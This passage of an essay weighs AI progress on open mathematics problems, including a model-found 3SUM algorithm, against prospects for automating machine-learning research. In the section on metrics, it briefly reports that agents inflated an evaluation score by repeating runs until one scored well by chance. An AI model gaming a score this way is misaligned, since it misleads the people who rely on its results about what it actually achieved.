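By June the results were much better. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers to ten new questions, and Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that answers to seven of the ten passed. That figure combines the results of four AI systems, so it's possible that no single system solved all seven. The questions also differed from the earlier ones.

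Results on well-known open problems came quickly, starting in May. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture that month. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released papers on 372 open problems at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

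In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged that mathematics had probably sped up but found the value of the extra work difficult to measure. The best count so far comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published in December. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in one year was four. Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, so the count does not measure what models do alone.

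Even so, it refutes the broadest version of the sceptics' view, that a model can only return what people already know. Claim 1 could still be true, because it says only that models do worse further from their data. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of 9%. The other 91% may have needed ideas further from published mathematics, or they may have been harder for other reasons. Nobody has sorted them in a way that would distinguish these explanations.

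### How a model refuted the 3SUM hypothesis

The paper on one result explains both how it works and how the model found it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points of a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of tiny improvements, computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower either exponent. They used it to argue that many other problems were hard too, by showing that a faster method for any of them would give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest paths.

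*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. An internal Anthropic model discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

Both problems can be converted into one about matrices. Take a tall matrix with N rows and D columns, where D is much smaller than N, and multiply it by a wide one with D rows and N columns. The product has N² entries, each a sum of D products. Suppose that only N²/√D of those entries matter. Working them out one at a time takes

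(N²/√D) × D = N²√D

steps, and the best earlier way to calculate the whole product takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063, which is less than one step per entry of the full product.

It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly applies a small identity by Arnold Schönhage. The identity does two unrelated calculations together. One multiplies each of three numbers by each of three others, and the other adds up four products. Done separately, they need 9 + 4 = 13 multiplications, but the identity needs only ten. Applying it repeatedly produces a tree with the multiplications at the tips and gives many matrix products at once.

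The new idea is to skip every tip that no wanted entry needs. That sounds unpromising, because an entry needs more multiplications in the tree than it would if calculated directly. The saving comes from sharing. In the smallest case, the tree handles 19 matrix products together, and each entry is a sum of four products. An entry needs ten tips. One of them serves that entry alone, while each of the other nine also serves one entry in each of the other 18 matrix products. If half of the entries are wanted, then for every 19 entries the algorithm needs at most

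9.5 + 9 = 18.5

multiplications. Calculating the wanted ones directly would take 9.5 × 4 = 38, and using the tree to calculate all 19 would take 28. (This leaves out additions, which take up much of the paper's analysis.)

All the parts were in published papers, some more than 40 years old. The two authors knew them as well as anyone, and they mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches before and failed, including with a better-known family of identities. That family lies behind the fastest current methods for multiplying matrices. Schönhage's older identity is worse for ordinary multiplication, but its pattern of sharing makes the skipping work. The algorithm is therefore a recombination of known parts, but one that leading experts had missed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call it a new technique, which is also fair.

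An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a way to solve that problem faster, first for typical cases and then for all of them. It did this without human input, in a session of 16 million output tokens.

### Known parts in unfamiliar places

Other results from the autumn give the same mixed impression. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose responses appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a quite different branch of mathematics. Sauer found this known trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions, applied to problems where it was not known to be useful. He described the problems as "so different, they could not be farther apart" and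 the solutions as deeply creative.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the October release problem by problem. One paper in the release proves part of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. It rules out zeros in a wide strip, whereas earlier methods had ruled them out only in a very narrow one. The paper presents the advance as making two existing methods compatible, although it also contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis.

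Another paper settles whether any procedure can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck on the step of defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a particular kind of formula. The model's proof avoids that step. The small model in OMEGA almost never dropped the usual approach in this way, even after further training.

Counterexamples, which a sceptic could say take more searching than insight, are a minority of the AI results in two counts. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 October results as counterexamples, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

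Whether any of these results go beyond recombination depends on how strict the standard is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies a loose one. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he refers to "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do new things with them. A stricter standard would require a concept that other people build a field around, and it takes years to find out whether a result contains one. The looser standard may be enough for machine-learning research, since SDPO, the method that two agents failed to find in InnovationEval, was also a recombination.

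### Patel's case that machine learning is next

These results are the main reason Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI research. The argument in his November essay is mostly about mathematics, but he also cites company records, including an Anthropic report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel observes that models do best on well-scoped problems and thinks these matter more in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory was worth far more than settling any one conjecture. An AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model with less compute, and does not much care why it works. An agent that tried thousands of well-defined ideas and connected neighbouring fields would therefore be doing the most valuable kind of machine-learning research,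 even if the same approach produced few new concepts in mathematics.

One example is the Transformer, which Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented two years earlier than they did. Before 2017, many researchers had seen that attention, its central component, could spread training across chips and carry information over long stretches of text. His view is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. Anyone who knows what came later can pick out the right papers from 2015, but an agent at the time would have had to find them among all the others.

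Patel takes up an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a famous prize problem without that ability. His answer works if somebody has already asked the important questions, and in one sense machine learning's main question is always how to get a lower loss from the same compute. But someone still has to decide which of many possible changes to try, and agents did badly at this in the expert reviews. The 3SUM result slightly supports Patel, since the model found a better target than the one it had been given.

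Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued on X that a metric must be defined in a way that a model cannot cheat before anyone can improve it, and that defining it is most of the work of building general AI. Patel later replied that good metrics already exist, such as the loss on unseen text for pretraining. For general ability, he suggested measuring how quickly a model masters a new video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or whether a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that a method that improves one metric tends to help elsewhere. For example, researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

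The loss is a better metric than most fields have, but Wu's worry still applies to it. The loss depends on which text the developer holds out for testing. A new way of filtering data could make a model more useful but raise its loss on ordinary web pages, and someone would then have to judge whether the change was an improvement. The agents in InnovationEval had a clear score to raise, but they inflated it by repeating runs until one scored well by chance.

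Wu also thought Patel was skipping the hard part by assuming that AI would automate the work on data. Patel answered that in his own study of pretraining, the gains from data came mostly from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in any other subject, so an AI that could do their job could do it too.

A reader who uses AI at work every day complained that they had seen nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel largely agreed, but his forecast requires only that models be good at AI research, since better research would then fix their other weaknesses.

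### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

The most obvious difference between mathematics and machine-learning research is the cost of an attempt, which matters because a model that rarely succeeds needs many attempts. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes how little effort an attempt in mathematics now takes. Someone gives a public model a link to an open problem, encourages it and waits an hour or two. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of an average result in the October release at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, a 9% success rate raises this to about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem solved.

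Developers do not always report how many problems their systems failed to solve. OpenAI announced ten results at the start of August, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried. Willison understood the cost to be under $2,000 per result, though the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could also mean $2,000 for all ten.

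The Navier–Stokes solution is at the other extreme. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, puts the effort at 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, which he compares to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. The table below sets these figures beside some from machine learning. Its costs are based on $50 to $100 per million tokens, the range implied by Leech and colleagues' estimates, and $2 per chip-hour, so they could be a few times too high or too low.

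| Work | Resources | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average result in OpenAI's October release | 1–20 million tokens | $100–$1,000 |
| 3SUM and shortest-paths algorithm | 16 million output tokens | $800–$1,600 |
| One agent's chip budget in InnovationEval | 3,000 chip-hours | $6,000 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million chip-hours | $5.6 million |
| Navier–Stokes solution | 130 billion tokens | $6.5–13 million |

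The most expensive work in mathematics costs about as much as training a large model, but a developer learns more for the money. Ten thousand agents working on a proof can drop thousands of bad ideas along the way and share the good ones, while a training run of the same price mostly tests how well one recipe works.

Mathematics and machine learning differ even more in how results are checked. Of the 372 October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but that can be quick. The statement for the result on the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long. In the days after the release, OpenAI withdrew or repaired a few of the proofs that people had to check by reading, much as happens with proofs written by humans.

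A training experiment never gives that kind of certainty, because identical runs differ by chance. Suppose a new method improves the loss by half as much as the typical variation between runs (one standard deviation). For the improvement to stand out by three standard errors, a researcher needs

n = 2 × (3 / 0.5)² = 72

runs of each version. At $1 a run, the 144 runs cost $144. At the price of DeepSeek-V3 they would cost about $800 million, so developers test small improvements in small models instead.

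The literature is also more open in mathematics than in machine learning. A model trained on public papers had everything it needed for the 3SUM result, while some of the methods behind frontier training runs are secret. The comparison with mathematics therefore fits an agent inside a leading AI company better than one outside.

The deepest difference is in how small cases relate to large ones. The new 3SUM algorithm is itself an extreme example of a method that pays off only at scale. Its advantage over the textbook method is a factor of n^0.0008, and even without the algorithm's enormous constant costs, that reaches 2 only when

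n = 2^(1/0.0008) = 2^1250 ≈ 10^376.

No computer will ever hold a list that long, so anyone who tested the algorithm by running it would conclude that it was useless. The model still found it, and a program verified it, because a proof covers every value of n. Machine learning has no theory that covers a training method at every scale, only fitted curves that may not extend to larger runs.

So the success in mathematics is strong evidence against the idea that models cannot find a result because it is new to the world, but much weaker evidence against claim 3. The models found a method whose benefit nobody could observe, but only because they did not need to observe the benefit.

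### Machine learning with cheap checks

If Patel is right, progress like that in mathematics should appear first in the parts of machine learning where results are cheap to check. A good place to look is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight chips as fast as they can, and must repeat the run enough times to show that the result was not luck. By January 2025, the record had fallen from 45 minutes to under three. At $2 per chip-hour, a three-minute run costs about 80 cents, far less than an attempt at an open problem in mathematics.

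Agents were poor at this at first. In 2025 Bingchen Zhao and colleagues turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code behind one record and had to produce the next improvement. The agents struggled even when the researchers described the improvement to them. A year later GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's one-chip version, and Fable 5 beat the human record in a similar contest for image classifiers. This matches the trend in mathematics, though people have published so much about both contests that the models' familiarity with them must help.

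Some quick checks already matter for very large training runs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite a program many times and an automatic score decides which versions to keep. It made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Testing a kernel takes seconds, and the measured gain needs little extrapolation to the large run, which performs the same calculation.

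New training methods are a harder case, as the speedrun's best-known product, the optimizer Muon, shows. Muon first succeeded there in October 2024, in runs that cost a few dollars. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then reported that, with some adjustments, Muon needed only about half the compute of AdamW, the usual choice. It went on to train a trillion-parameter model with a version of Muon. How much compute Muon saves in such large runs is disputed. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned both kinds of optimizer carefully and found that the advantage of Muon and its relatives shrank from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion.

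People discovered Muon, but an agent that could set speed records at will might find many similar methods. Testing each one in larger models, the final step, would still cost about as much as before.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo on what automation would bring

One of the main questions in a debate that Patel hosted at the end of November was how much that last step matters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at 10% to 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%.

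Erdil doubts what he calls a software-only singularity. In that scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI. An explosion would require this loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect that.

The time needed for large gains in research efficiency depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less or more time than the one before. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first doubling takes six months in both cases. If each further doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about 19 months. If each takes 130% as long, because good ideas become harder to find or need larger experiments, ten doublings take about 21 years.

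Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could come in 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and thinks weaknesses such as the large amount of data models need to learn something would then disappear fairly quickly. This directly answers claim 4, because even if models are limited today, automated researchers would work on those limits.

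Neither of them gave distance from the training data as the main reason for a forecast. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
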